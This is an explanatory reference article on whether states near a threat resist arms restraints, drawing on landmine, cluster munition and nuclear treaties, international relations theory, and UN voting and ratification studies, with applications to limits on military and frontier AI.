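# How closeness to a threat affects willingness to accept restraints on AI

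## What is meant by closeness to a threat, and by restraint?

Arms control is the practice of limiting weapons by agreement. Prohibitions on poison date from antiquity, but states usually compete in weapons without such limits, as the think tank CNAS observed in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). Governments and companies now argue over similar limits on artificial intelligence (AI). One claim made in debates over both weapons and AI is that the closer a state or company is to a threat, the less willing it is to accept a restraint on the technology it might use to meet that threat.

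Finland's withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention, the international ban on landmines, fits the claim. Finland left on 10 January 2026, and its Ministry for Foreign Affairs, in *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, attributed the decision to the country's defence needs after Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine. The 1997 convention, formally the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which their victims set off. A state that joins must destroy its stocks within four years and clear its mined land within ten, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearbook of a coalition of campaign groups.

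### Distance, time and capability

An external threat is the prospect of attack or coercion by another state. It may be close in distance, as with a hostile neighbour, in time, if an attack could come within weeks, or in capability, if the rival already has the weapons and skill to attack. Finland's president touched on all three within a few lines (Stubb, in *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb on withdrawal*). He noted that Finland has a long border with Russia but faces no "immediate military threat", so by his account the danger was close in distance but not in time. His next remark, "We have seen how Russia wages war today", is mostly about capability.

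Keeping these apart matters because the border was just as long in 2012, the year Finland joined the convention according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's country profile *Finland*. Distance alone cannot explain why Finland accepted the ban in one decade and left it in the next. Something else changed, either Russia's means of attack or Finland's reading of its intentions. Statistical studies usually measure external threat by counting rivalries or armed disputes, which may miss such a change because a government can come to fear a neighbour more without any new clash.

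Geographic distance probably matters least with AI. Software crosses borders easily, and people usually worry about how soon a rival will have a capable system and what the rival could do with it.

### Fear of an enemy and fear of the weapon

A state can also fear the weapon itself. Danger from the technology is the harm that a weapon or AI system may do to anyone, including its owner, regardless of who the enemy is. Landmines are a clear example because they stay in the ground after the soldiers leave. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. MAG, a mine-clearing charity, put the civilian share of that year's casualties at 84%.

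This danger can raise support for a ban even while an enemy is attacking. At the end of 2024, at least 15.79 square kilometres of Lebanon still held mines and another 4.67 held unexploded cluster munitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). People cannot safely farm such land. Mines and other explosive remnants killed at least 167 people there between 2015 and 2024, and the UN force in the country estimated in 2023 that they affected at least 200,000. On 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict, Lebanon became the 162nd party to the Ottawa Convention.

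Fear of an enemy had discouraged Lebanon from joining the Mine Ban Treaty for some twenty years. Lebanese governments had shown interest since the early 2000s but said the security situation stood in the way. JURIST's *Rights group hails Lebanon’s accession to the Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) recounts the argument that mines along the southern border and the Blue Line, which the UN drew between Lebanon and Israel, were critical in preventing attacks.

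How much Lebanon gave up is less certain. Its representatives had stated in 2019 that the army did not use, stockpile, produce or transfer anti-personnel mines, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Siem Reap Angkor* (2025), a status document that gives the positions of states outside the treaty. If that was accurate, Lebanon had no stockpile to destroy. But it did take on a duty to clear mined land, including any on the border that its officials had once valued as a barrier.

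States contaminated with mines do not always join the mine ban convention. Egypt has millions of mines left over from the Second World War, and it objects that the convention does not require the states that laid them to clear them. Viet Nam estimates that clearing its land would take a hundred years at the current pace. Both governments face a real danger, but the treaty's terms look to them like an extra burden.

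### Kinds of restraint

A restraint is any limit on building, holding or using a technology. Much of the evidence on how states treat such limits comes from two more treaties.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions followed in 2008, inspired by the landmine ban. It prohibits weapons that scatter bomblets over a wide area. Many of these bomblets fail to explode and then act like landmines.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has separate protocols, each of which prohibits or regulates a type of weapon, such as lasers that blind permanently. Its amended protocol on mines sets rules for their use but leaves them legal.

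CNAS sorted restraints by the stage at which they apply, from access to the underlying technology to use in war. The table adds transparency and pauses. Its AI examples are illustrations, several of which no state has adopted.

| Kind of restraint | What it limits | Example with weapons | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | Access to the underlying technology | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Export controls on advanced chips |
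| Ban | Developing, making or holding a weapon | Ottawa Convention | A prohibition on weapons that attack people with no human decision |
| Numerical cap | The quantity a state may hold | Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | A ceiling on the computing power for training one model |
| Rule of use | What forces may do with a weapon they keep | CCW protocol on mines | Human approval before each strike |
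| Transparency | Secrecy about holdings and activities | Annual reports under the Ottawa Convention | Reports on safety tests and incidents |
| Pause | An activity, for a fixed or open period | Moratoriums on mine exports | A halt to the training of larger models |

The same government often accepts one kind of restraint and refuses another. India is a party to the CCW's mine protocol, which in its view accommodates the defence needs of states with "long and difficult borders", but it has not joined the Ottawa Convention. Pakistan's position is similar. South Korea refuses to join the Ottawa ban because of what it calls the unique security situation on its peninsula, yet it extended its moratorium on mine exports indefinitely in 1997 and voluntarily removed 167 mines in 2024. An export moratorium does little to weaken such a state's defences, since it can still use the mines it does not sell.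 A finding that threatened states resist restraint should therefore specify the kind of restraint.

Transparency is riskiest for states under threat. CNAS pointed out that the openness that might calm a competitor can also expose weak points in a state's own forces. Verification, which is how parties check that others keep an agreement, carries the same risk.

### Signs of willingness

Researchers infer willingness from what governments do, because they cannot observe it directly. A government may vote for a resolution, or sign a treaty to declare that it intends to join. A state that has signed becomes legally bound by ratifying the treaty. (A state that did not sign can join in a single step, called accession, as Finland and Lebanon both did.) Researchers can then look at whether the state complies and whether it later withdraws.

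A vote is the weakest of these signs. In 2024 the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about carrying out the Ottawa Convention. A provisional table in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention document shows that 15 of the 31 states then outside the treaty voted in favour, including China, Singapore and Morocco. Singapore has argued that a blanket ban "may be counter-productive". Morocco keeps minefields along its defence line in Western Sahara and has put off joining until the dispute there ends. The resolution did not require any of these states to give up mines, so a government could vote yes out of principle or for its reputation without changing its defence plans.

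Destroying a stockpile is different because an army cannot quickly undo it. Finland destroyed more than one million mines between 2012 and 2015 and kept under 16,000 for training in detection and clearance. Leaving the convention did not restore the destroyed mines. The foreign ministry wrote only that Finland could now start planning to reintroduce mines, and Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reported plans for new production. So Finland actually went without the weapon for some years. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 parties have finished destroying their stocks, which totaled more than 55 million mines.

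Ratification falls somewhere between the two. Greece and Ukraine are both parties, but they still hold about 261,000 and 3.4 million mines respectively that they have a duty to destroy, with no completion date given. How much destruction shows also depends on what the state had to begin with. A country with no mines and no plans for any can comply perfectly without giving anything up, so its compliance is little evidence of how it would act with an enemy at the border.

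A treaty's rules affect which states can withdraw from it, so withdrawals are an incomplete measure of unwillingness, even though withdrawal looks like the clearest sign of it. The Ottawa Convention's withdrawal clause, the article that sets out how a party may leave, requires six months' notice and a full explanation of the reasons. If the state is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months run out, the withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. A government that wants to use mines in a war therefore has to leave before the fighting starts. As a result, completed withdrawals will include states that fear a war but not those already in one. Ukraine, for example, tried to suspend the treaty instead, and the other parties rejected the move. The required explanation is also useful evidence, though a government has good reason to give the motive that other members will find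 easiest to forgive.

### Why a consensus rule gives every member a veto

How a forum makes decisions also affects what we can learn from its record. The CCW works by consensus, so a single objection blocks a proposal, however many parties support it. The prospect of an objection is usually enough to make the other parties soften the text beforehand.

At the CCW's conference on autonomous weapons in November 2026, a majority of states favoured a legally binding agreement. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots put the number at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", and the 128 parties settled on "elaborate", the conference president told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)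 attributed the shortfall to opposition from the United States and Russia. A result reached by consensus measures the willingness of the most reluctant party, so it is a poor guide to what the other states would accept.

The Ottawa Convention has the opposite weakness, because reluctant states could not block it but could stay out. Russia, China, India and the United States have not joined, and the United States has argued that it still needs mines on the Korean peninsula. The ban was much stricter than the CCW's rules on mines, but it bound Finland and not Russia, as Stubb mentioned when he announced Finland's withdrawal.

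### Autonomous weapons, other military AI and frontier AI

Limits on AI may apply to autonomous weapons, other military AI or frontier AI. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Other military AI includes software that sorts intelligence, plans supplies or suggests targets while a person still decides whether to use force. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies build most of these models, largely for civilian customers, but armed forces may use them too.

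Evidence from older weapons applies better to autonomous weapons than to military AI in general. Autonomous weapons are fairly similar to landmines, since both can strike without anyone deciding to at that moment, and a state can ban or regulate either with little effect on the civilian economy. Military AI in general is harder to separate from civilian technology. CNAS argued that because AI, unlike landmines and missiles, has countless non-military uses, a ban on every military application is probably infeasible, though rules for particular uses may be possible.

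The comparison is even looser for frontier AI. A limit on the most capable models would affect medicine and commerce as well as defence, and the technology could endanger the developer's own country as easily as a rival's. The feared rival may also be another company, in which case the threat is the loss of customers, staff or investment, not an attack.

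## Why might a threatened state refuse a restraint, or seek one?

No world government enforces agreements between states, so a state that gives up a weapon has little protection if its rival keeps the same weapon. Some scholars conclude that a threatened state will almost always refuse a restraint. Others reply that such a state may have the most to gain from a limit on its enemy.

### The security dilemma

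States may keep arming even when none of them wants a war. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced this partly to the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping lanes, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. The British objected when Germany built a powerful fleet of its own. Jervis agreed that Germany built its fleet against Britain, but he thought the British often overlooked how exposed German colonies and trade already were to the Royal Navy.

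Jervis described the choice with two games in which each state either holds back or arms. In the Stag Hunt, both states like mutual restraint best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each would most like to arm while the other holds back, so if they play only once, arming is the only rational choice. The worst result in either game is to hold back while the rival arms. A state would therefore give up its ability to arm if the others did too, but otherwise it has an interest in keeping it.

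Closeness to a threat matters because it makes that worst result more damaging. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions because it was an island. Austria had strong neighbours all around and would have been in grave danger by then, so it had to pay attention to every conflict. Similar reasoning divided Americans over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

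Jervis thought a threatened state could still accept restraints. Inspection can reassure both sides, and so can moving in small steps, because neither side loses much if the other cheats on one of them. If defence is easier than attack, and states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a state can also protect itself without greatly alarming its neighbours. By this logic, a threatened state should be more willing to limit offensive weapons than defensive ones. This may partly explain why landmines are hard to restrict. They mainly help the side holding ground, so a ban takes protection away from a state that expects an invasion.

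### The arms control paradox

The strategist Colin Gray was more pessimistic. In *House of Cards* (1992), he described what he called the arms control paradox, in which the more states are inclined to fight one another, the less interest they have in significant limits on their weapons. Bauer condensed this to the claim that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), Trachtenberg gave the example of the United States, which neither wants nor needs arms agreements with Britain or France, while the countries whose arms it would want to limit are adversaries whose goals conflict with its own.

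Gray's reasoning is roughly that states arm because they have a political quarrel. As the quarrel gets worse, the weapons that could decide it become more valuable, so neither side will give them up. Once the quarrel has cooled, the two sides can agree, but by then they are unlikely to fight anyway. According to Risse (2022), in *External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control*, Gray thought this held whether attack or defence had the advantage, so he rejected the exceptions that Jervis allowed.

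Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, applied the paradox to Russia and China. In his view, both want to overturn the existing world order and are building up their forces to do it, so neither will accept a meaningful limit or keep to one. According to an occasional paper from his institute, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the United States also tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, a state that signs an agreement may end up the only one restrained by it.

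The historical evidence for this is mixed. Trachtenberg pointed out that the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American forces came after the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. But that treaty limited defences against missiles, so the build-up did not break it and might have happened without it. Perkovich recounted in *No Losers* that the Soviet Union did violate the treaty with a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and then corrected the violation. Russia later cheated on the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, and that treaty collapsed.

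Perkovich's main reply to the paradox was that pursuing restraint can itself improve relations between states. In January 1967, President Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. He warned that if both countries built missile defences and the weapons to defeat them, each would pay "colossal costs" and be little safer. The letter began the process that led to the ABM Treaty and the first limits on long-range missiles.

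The paradox is also hard to disprove, because any failure by enemies to agree supports it, and a defender can call any agreement they do reach unimportant. To test it fairly, researchers would have to decide beforehand which limits count as important.

### Limits bind the enemy too

Gray's argument is mainly about what a threatened state gives up. In *Realists as Optimists* (1994/95), the political scientist Charles Glaser pointed out that an arms limit also applies to the adversary, so a state that fears attack can gain from it. Realists explain what states do mainly by their search for security in a world without a higher authority. Glaser accepted that starting point, and his argument doesn't require goodwill between the parties. Whether a state should arm or seek a limit depends on its circumstances, particularly on the balance between attack and defence.

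A build-up can also make a state less secure. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), Glaser asked whether arming is the best way for a given state to protect itself, and distinguished races that the state's situation requires from those that leave it worse off. Mearsheimer, another realist, objected that the fuller theory Glaser published in 2010 is normative and not explanatory. Even if a threatened state would be wise to seek a limit, that does not show that threatened states do so.

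States may also seek limits to gain an advantage over a rival. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) described agreements that restrict the adversary more tightly, or that limit both sides equally on a weapon the adversary is better at making. In the naval treaties between the world wars, Britain and the United States held Japan to a ratio of six to their ten. A threatened state has good reason to want terms like these, but its rival has as much reason to refuse them or, as Perkovich noted, to cheat or withdraw later if the balance turns against it.

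Risse argued that a threat increases both the drawbacks and the benefits of a restraint, because the state needs its weapons more but also has more reason to want its enemy limited. If the two effects are about equal, they cancel out. They may not be equal when the enemy is a major power, one of the few states with worldwide influence, because such a state can often shape an agreement so that it stays largely unrestricted. A smaller neighbour then bears the full drawbacks of the restraint and gets little benefit. Risse went on to test this idea against UN votes.

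### Why inspection can make a state less safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argued that the fear of a rival cheating in secret cannot fully explain why states refuse restraints, because a state can prove that it is not arming by letting inspectors in. If the inspectors can see enough, they will catch any cheating quickly, and the other side can respond. It then makes no difference whether the rival is trustworthy or wants to overturn the world order. This contradicts Trachtenberg, who held that hostile intentions alone are enough to rule out an agreement.

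Coe and Vaynman's explanation for the shortage of agreements is that inspectors see more than the banned weapons. A visit to a military base may confirm that it holds no forbidden missiles and also reveal how to attack it. In their mathematical model, one state can arm and the other can monitor it, and a deal has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency.** The chance of catching a violation must be high enough that cheating does not pay. The required chance rises with how quickly the state could arm and how much it would gain.
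- **Security.** The inspections must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information in a war or an arms race than keep the deal.

Suppose, using made-up percentages, that a state will cheat unless inspectors have at least a 70% chance of catching it, but that access giving them more than a 50% chance would make the state an easy target. No level of inspection could then deter cheating without making the state an easy target, even though both states would be better off with a deal. If inspection revealed nothing of military use, the model implies that the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

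Iraq shows how dangerous inspection can look to the state being inspected. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had stopped making weapons of mass destruction, but it was also trying to bring down Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections of Saddam's palaces and of the security office that both hid the programmes and guarded him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and captured recordings show Iraqi officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, which contributed to the 2003 war.

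Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material were. France, which relied on a British promise of protection against Germany, might then have stopped believing that promise. The naval treaties, by contrast, needed no inspectors, because large warships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could count them.

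Better-designed inspections can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to look for intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American policymakers eventually decided they could not accept the proposal either. The two countries later agreed on narrower access, including a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

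Coe and Vaynman calculated that the arms races in these three settings made up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the inspection problem caused. But their cases do suggest that a threatened state may have an honest reason to keep inspectors out, and that the problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Cyber weapons, for example, should be harder to limit than warships, which are large and look different from civilian ships. Neutral inspectors and better satellites could help, although a state may suspect that some of the neutral inspectors are spying for its enemy.

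### An acceptance condition

A short formula can show when a threat pushes a state towards a restraint and when it pushes the state away. The acceptance condition is this reference's own illustration and does not come from the literature. A state accepts a restraint if

t(qd − c) + h − s > 0

where

- t is the chance of war,
- c is what the state loses in a war because it lacks the weapon,
- d is what it gains in a war if the rival lacks the weapon,
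- q is rival coverage, the likelihood that the rival is in fact held to the same restraint,
- h is the sum of the benefits that do not depend on war, such as lower spending or land free of mines,
- s is the cost of being inspected.

The bracketed term is the restraint's effect on the state's position in a war. The state loses c for certain but gains d only if the restraint binds the rival. Multiplying by t gives this effect more weight as war becomes more likely. The term h accounts for danger from the technology itself. A weapon that harms its owner's citizens in peacetime makes a restraint worth more, whoever the enemy is.

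Suppose c = 10, d = 12 and h − s = 0.5. The table gives the value of the restraint at three levels of threat.

| Chance of war (t) | Rival not covered (q = 0) | Even chance of coverage (q = 0.5) | Rival very likely covered (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 0.20 | −1.50 | −0.30 | 0.66 |

With no rival coverage, the state accepts the restraint when the chance of war is 0.02 and refuses it when the chance is 0.2. Its decision changes at 0.05, where the peacetime benefits equal the expected loss in war. With coverage of 0.9, the same state accepts at 0.2 and values the restraint more than it did when it was safe. A higher chance of war increases the restraint's expected net gain or loss in war, depending on its terms. In this example, the terms produce a net gain in war when coverage (q) is above 10/12, or about 0.83, because the expected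 gain from limiting the rival then exceeds the loss from going without the weapon.

Gray's paradox fits the first column and Glaser's reply fits the last. Finland's position under the Ottawa Convention was close to the first column, because Russia had not joined. A weapon that helps defenders more than attackers is a harder case, because d may be smaller than c for a state that expects to be invaded. If d were 8, the state would be worse off in a war even if coverage were certain, and only the peacetime benefits could give it a reason to accept.

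### What the formula leaves out

Giving up a weapon may change the chance of war, which the formula treats as fixed. An enemy may see an opportunity to attack, or it may feel safer and stop preparing for war. Even a small change could outweigh everything else. Suppose war would be a loss of 100 for the state on the same scale. A restraint that raised the chance of war by 0.01 would then add an expected loss of about 1, enough to turn the 0.66 in the table into a refusal. A restraint that lowered the chance by 0.02 would add an expected gain of about 2, enough to outweigh the −1.5. Much of the disagreement between supporters of deterrence and people who worry about the security dilemma is over which of these changes is more likely.

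The other quantities may also depend on the threat. If Trachtenberg is right, the rivals most likely to attack are also the most likely to cheat, so q falls as t rises. A state that faced a 0.2 chance of war and could count on coverage of only 0.3 would be at −0.78. Inspection probably also does more harm under threat, because what inspectors learn is most useful to an enemy that plans to act on it.

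Leaders can also misjudge the danger. Jervis stressed that they act on the vulnerability they feel, which may differ from the real situation. Between the wars, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did, and each view carried risks. French policy in the 1920s may have fed hostility. The British later treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, which Jervis thought helped destroy Europe. Near the switching point, a small error is enough to change a state's decision. With no rival coverage, a state that faces a 0.04 chance of war but believes the chance is 0.06 will refuse a restraint that would have benefited it.

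The formula also treats the state as a single decision-maker. Perkovich argued that negotiated restraint becomes impossible when leaders expect a compromise to do them more harm at home than good abroad. In the United States, arms control usually needs the support of military leaders, who often want money for other weapons in return. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the Nixon administration was using arms talks to "sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". Coe and Vaynman gave domestic politics a smaller role. They argued that hawks can block agreements only because each side finds the monitoring that would satisfy the hawks too dangerous to accept.

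Domestic politics can distort offers of restraint as well as refusals. Perkovich wrote that recent American administrations have urged China to join arms talks on terms they knew it would reject, because the offer helped win money in Washington for new weapons.

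## Do threatened states and publics support restraints less, across many countries?

If Gray's paradox held everywhere, governments with dangerous enemies would support restraints less than other governments. For a long time the evidence came from single countries or regions, such as the failed arms talks in the Middle East, and any one of them might have been an exception. Researchers have since compared many countries using UN votes, treaty ratifications and opinion surveys. Their results differ, partly because they measured different things.

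### Scoring votes at the United Nations

Risse studied 1,178 resolutions on arms control that the UN General Assembly adopted between 1994 and 2017. Because some resolutions weaken restraints, for example by calling for looser export controls, he and an assistant read each one and judged whether it strengthened or weakened arms control. If it clearly strengthened arms control, a yes vote scored 1, an abstention 0.5 and a no 0. He reversed these scores for resolutions that clearly weakened it. When a resolution was mostly favourable to arms control but had a disputed passage, he counted an abstention as support, since a government might object only to that passage.

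Most scores are high, with an average of 0.939, partly because governments adopt many resolutions by consensus. Japan had the highest average at 0.980 and the United States the lowest at 0.808. The American score also varied by president, from 0.742 under George W. Bush to 0.843 under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama. The differences between threatened states and others were much smaller than that gap of 0.1.

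He measured external threat by rivalry, a relationship in which war is a real possibility and both states prepare for it, and by militarised disputes, which require an actual incident during the year. His statistical models compared states while holding constant factors such as democracy, wealth, trade and NATO membership.

The table shows his main results. The p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if there were no real link, so a lower p-value is stronger evidence of a link.

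| States compared with others of their kind | Difference in support | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| States with any rival | −0.001 | 0.56 |
| States in a militarised dispute | 0.000 | 0.73 |
| Weaker states with a major power as rival | −0.010 | below 0.001 |
| Major powers with another major power as rival | +0.010 | 0.73 |
| States in a civil war (conventional weapons only) | +0.008 | below 0.01 |
| States with nuclear weapons | −0.057 | below 0.001 |

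### No general effect of rivalry

States with a rival voted almost exactly like states without one. Too little data can also produce a result like that, so Risse checked whether a meaningful effect was still plausible. He set the smallest meaningful effect at −0.005, which corresponds to a state moving one step, from yes to abstention or from abstention to no, on one resolution in 100. His 90% confidence interval for rivalry ran from −0.004 to 0.002, so even an effect that small is unlikely.

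*External threats and state support for arms control* (Risse, 2024) gives two possible explanations for this result. Rivalry may not affect how states vote, or, as Risse had expected, it may add benefits and drawbacks to a restraint that cancel each other out. The votes cannot show which explanation is right. An average near zero could also hide large effects on individual states if threat pushes some towards a restraint and others away from it, as the acceptance condition implies.

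Having nuclear weapons was associated with a much bigger drop in support than having a rival was. This suggests that votes depend more on what a government would have to give up than on whether it has an enemy. But the two are hard to separate, because if a state built nuclear weapons in response to a rival, a model that holds nuclear weapons constant removes part of the rivalry's effect. Risse acknowledged this kind of problem and ran the models with different sets of controls. Rivalry still made no clear difference.

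His measure of threat is also crude. It records only whether a state has a rival in a given year, not how near the rival is or how frightened the government feels. A state with an old, quiet rivalry counts the same as one that expects an invasion. The voting data end in 2017, five years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Weaker states that face a major power

Risse's result changed when he took into account who the rival was. He counted China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as major powers. Weaker states with a major power as a rival scored 0.010 lower than other weaker states, which amounts to one step down on about two resolutions in 100. Major powers that had another major power as a rival showed no such drop.

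Risse (2025), in *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control*, had expected this if major powers bend agreements to suit themselves. He added that they can also put heavier limits on their rivals. Two major powers can block each other's attempts to do this, so each still has something to gain.

One of his examples is the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales. Negotiators accepted many demands from the United States, the largest arms exporter, to win its support. North Korea objected that the treaty favoured exporters over importers. Another is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five states as nuclear powers and prohibits all other members from getting nuclear weapons. Iran complained that such instruments are "only useful if you are a friend of the great powers".

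If this explanation is right, major powers should support restraints more when their rival is weaker, because the rival will bear most of the burden. Risse found that they did, by about 0.03, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from that result because it rests on only seven countries.

A simpler explanation is that a major power is a more dangerous enemy. Risse replied that nuclear-armed rivals should then have an even larger effect, and they did not. This counts against the simpler explanation but does not rule it out, because a government may worry more about a large army next door than about a nuclear attack it considers very unlikely.

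Even if he is right about the cause, the effect is small, about a tenth of the difference between Bush and the other two American presidents. Because it is an average, it is also weak evidence about any one state that borders a major power.

### Civil war and the harm weapons do at home

Civil war was associated with slightly more support for limits on conventional weapons, even though such limits usually restrict a government more than the rebels it is fighting. The difference of 0.008 is equivalent to one step more support on about three of the 193 resolutions on the subject. Risse argued that governments also consider the harm that mines and small arms do to their people and economies, which is the danger from the technology itself.

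To check this, he read 446 speeches on conventional arms control by governments with a civil war at home. In 122 of them, the speaker cited the war to justify the government's position. Of these speeches, 116 mentioned benefits of restraint and 29 mentioned drawbacks. Uganda backed the ban on cluster munitions because of their effect on civilians, and Sudan cited terrorist groups' use of mines when it supported the Ottawa Convention. Sri Lanka complained that a moratorium on mine exports had cut off supplies to its own forces. The Democratic Republic of the Congo said that buying more arms would hold back social progress, but not buying them would leave the country exposed.

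Speeches are weak evidence of motive, because governments choose what to talk about and usually prefer to give a humanitarian reason rather than a selfish one. India gave 73 of the 446 speeches, and eight countries with civil wars gave none.

The voting result did not hold in the Middle East, where states in civil wars were less supportive, and it disappeared when Risse included nuclear and other weapons. In his two studies of rivalry, which covered all weapons and used different controls, conflict at home was associated with slightly less support. So the finding applies to weapons that were already hurting people in the country. A government may have no similar reason to limit a weapon whose harm it has not yet seen.

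### Ratification of conventional weapons treaties

Karlas (2023), in *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, studied ratification of the CCW, the Ottawa Convention and the Convention on Cluster Munitions. His conclusion was closer to Gray's. He argued that an insecure external environment prevents or delays ratification, and that democracies and states in regions where many others have ratified are more likely to join.

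Karlas used survival analysis to estimate how a state's circumstances affect the time it takes to ratify. The method can include states that have not yet ratified, which is important because there are many of them. When he wrote, 110 of 197 possible members had joined the cluster munitions ban after 13 years, and 125 had joined the CCW after some 40 years. The Ottawa Convention had 164 parties.

Karlas also argued that how much these factors matter depends on how much security states give up by joining each treaty. This fits India's preference for the CCW's mine rules over the Ottawa ban. But strictness alone cannot explain membership, because more states have joined the stricter Ottawa Convention than the CCW, and in less time.

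He also noted that these weapons can matter to states that face a threat but rarely get into armed disputes. In a study that counts only disputes, such a state's reluctance to join would look like evidence that threat does not matter.

A survival analysis still cannot prove that insecurity caused the delay. Insecure states may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, such as how much influence the army has over policy. The three treaties are also a small sample, and two of them are bans that leading military powers never joined. A threatened state may have stayed out because the treaty did not cover its rival, and might have accepted one that did.

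### Nuclear treaties

In *Why and when states adopt commitments on weapons of mass destruction*, Karlas proposed nearly the opposite, that an insecure environment speeds up ratification. He set out to test this on five treaties between 1963 and 2018. He expected states that already had the weapon a treaty covered, or were trying to get it, to hold back from ratifying.

The two arguments may be compatible. Most states have no nuclear weapons and no realistic prospect of building any, so they give up little by renouncing them and gain a good deal if a neighbour does the same. They give up more by renouncing landmines, because almost any army can use them and many already hold stocks. An insecure state could therefore join a nuclear treaty quickly but delay joining a mine ban, in both cases to protect its own security.

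Earlier research on the NPT mostly found that conflict discourages ratification. According to Karlas, several scholars, including Way and Sasikumar (2004), linked militarised disputes to less willingness to ratify. They also found that states allied with the United States or the Soviet Union were more willing. An alliance usually brings a security guarantee, a promise by a stronger state or an alliance to defend a weaker one, which reduces the weaker state's need for its own bomb.

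Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) pointed out that some states are readier than others to join treaties in general. If states with many disputes also tend to avoid treaties on trade or human rights, their absence from the NPT may have less to do with their enemies than the findings on threat suggest.

Regional rivalry can make states less willing to accept some nuclear treaties and more willing to accept others. *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* reviews research which found that security threats discourage states from setting up nuclear-weapon-free zones, but it also cites evidence that some states joined the NPT to "cement a nonproliferation bargain with regional rivals". The difference may depend on whether the rival was willing to join.

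*Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* is mainly about the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. States were more likely to commit to it if others in their region had. But this regional pressure worked only on states that had already made related promises, such as joining a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and that did not expect the ban to weaken their security.

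However, the study's measure of security does not capture closeness to a threat. It puts 44 states in the group that would feel less secure, because they own nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's. Canada and Estonia are both in this group as NATO members, although only Estonia borders Russia. The result mainly shows that states that depend on a weapon refuse to ban it. They may have come to depend on it because they feared an enemy, but some may now have other reasons, such as loyalty to an ally.

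### Why votes and ratifications give different answers

States such as China, Singapore and Morocco backed the Ottawa Convention in the General Assembly but did not join it, so a study of votes would count them as supporters and a study of ratification would not. The nuclear ban treaty is a larger example. In the data used to study it, 40 states had voted to adopt the treaty but had neither signed nor ratified it.

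States that sign a treaty do not always ratify it either. AMC Insights (2026), which draws on a database of 128 agreements, reports that 33 states have signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it. Of the nuclear ban treaty's signatories, 28% have not ratified it.

Threat is only one possible reason for these gaps. Risse avoided ratification as a measure because it also depends on domestic institutions and foreign pressure. The Obama administration supported the Arms Trade Treaty, but a Republican Congress prevented ratification. Colombia also backed the treaty, but its Constitutional Court rejected an early attempt to ratify it on procedural grounds. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly to avoid an American attack, yet a count of ratifications alone would have made it look the most willing of the three.

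Votes are also an imperfect measure of support for restraints, because a government may vote with its allies, in return for aid, or according to who wrote the resolution. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control*, a later study by Risse found that democracies support conventional arms control whoever proposes it, but are more supportive of nuclear limits only when other democracies initiate them. A government may therefore vote no as much from distrust of the proposer as from dislike of the restraint.

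Ratification is probably a better guide than the votes to whether a threatened state will give up something it needs, at least where the state has the weapon or wants it. Research on the Ottawa Convention that Risse cites supports this, since it found that states that had used mines were less committed to the ban. The votes are better evidence about restraints in general, including ones that no treaty yet covers.

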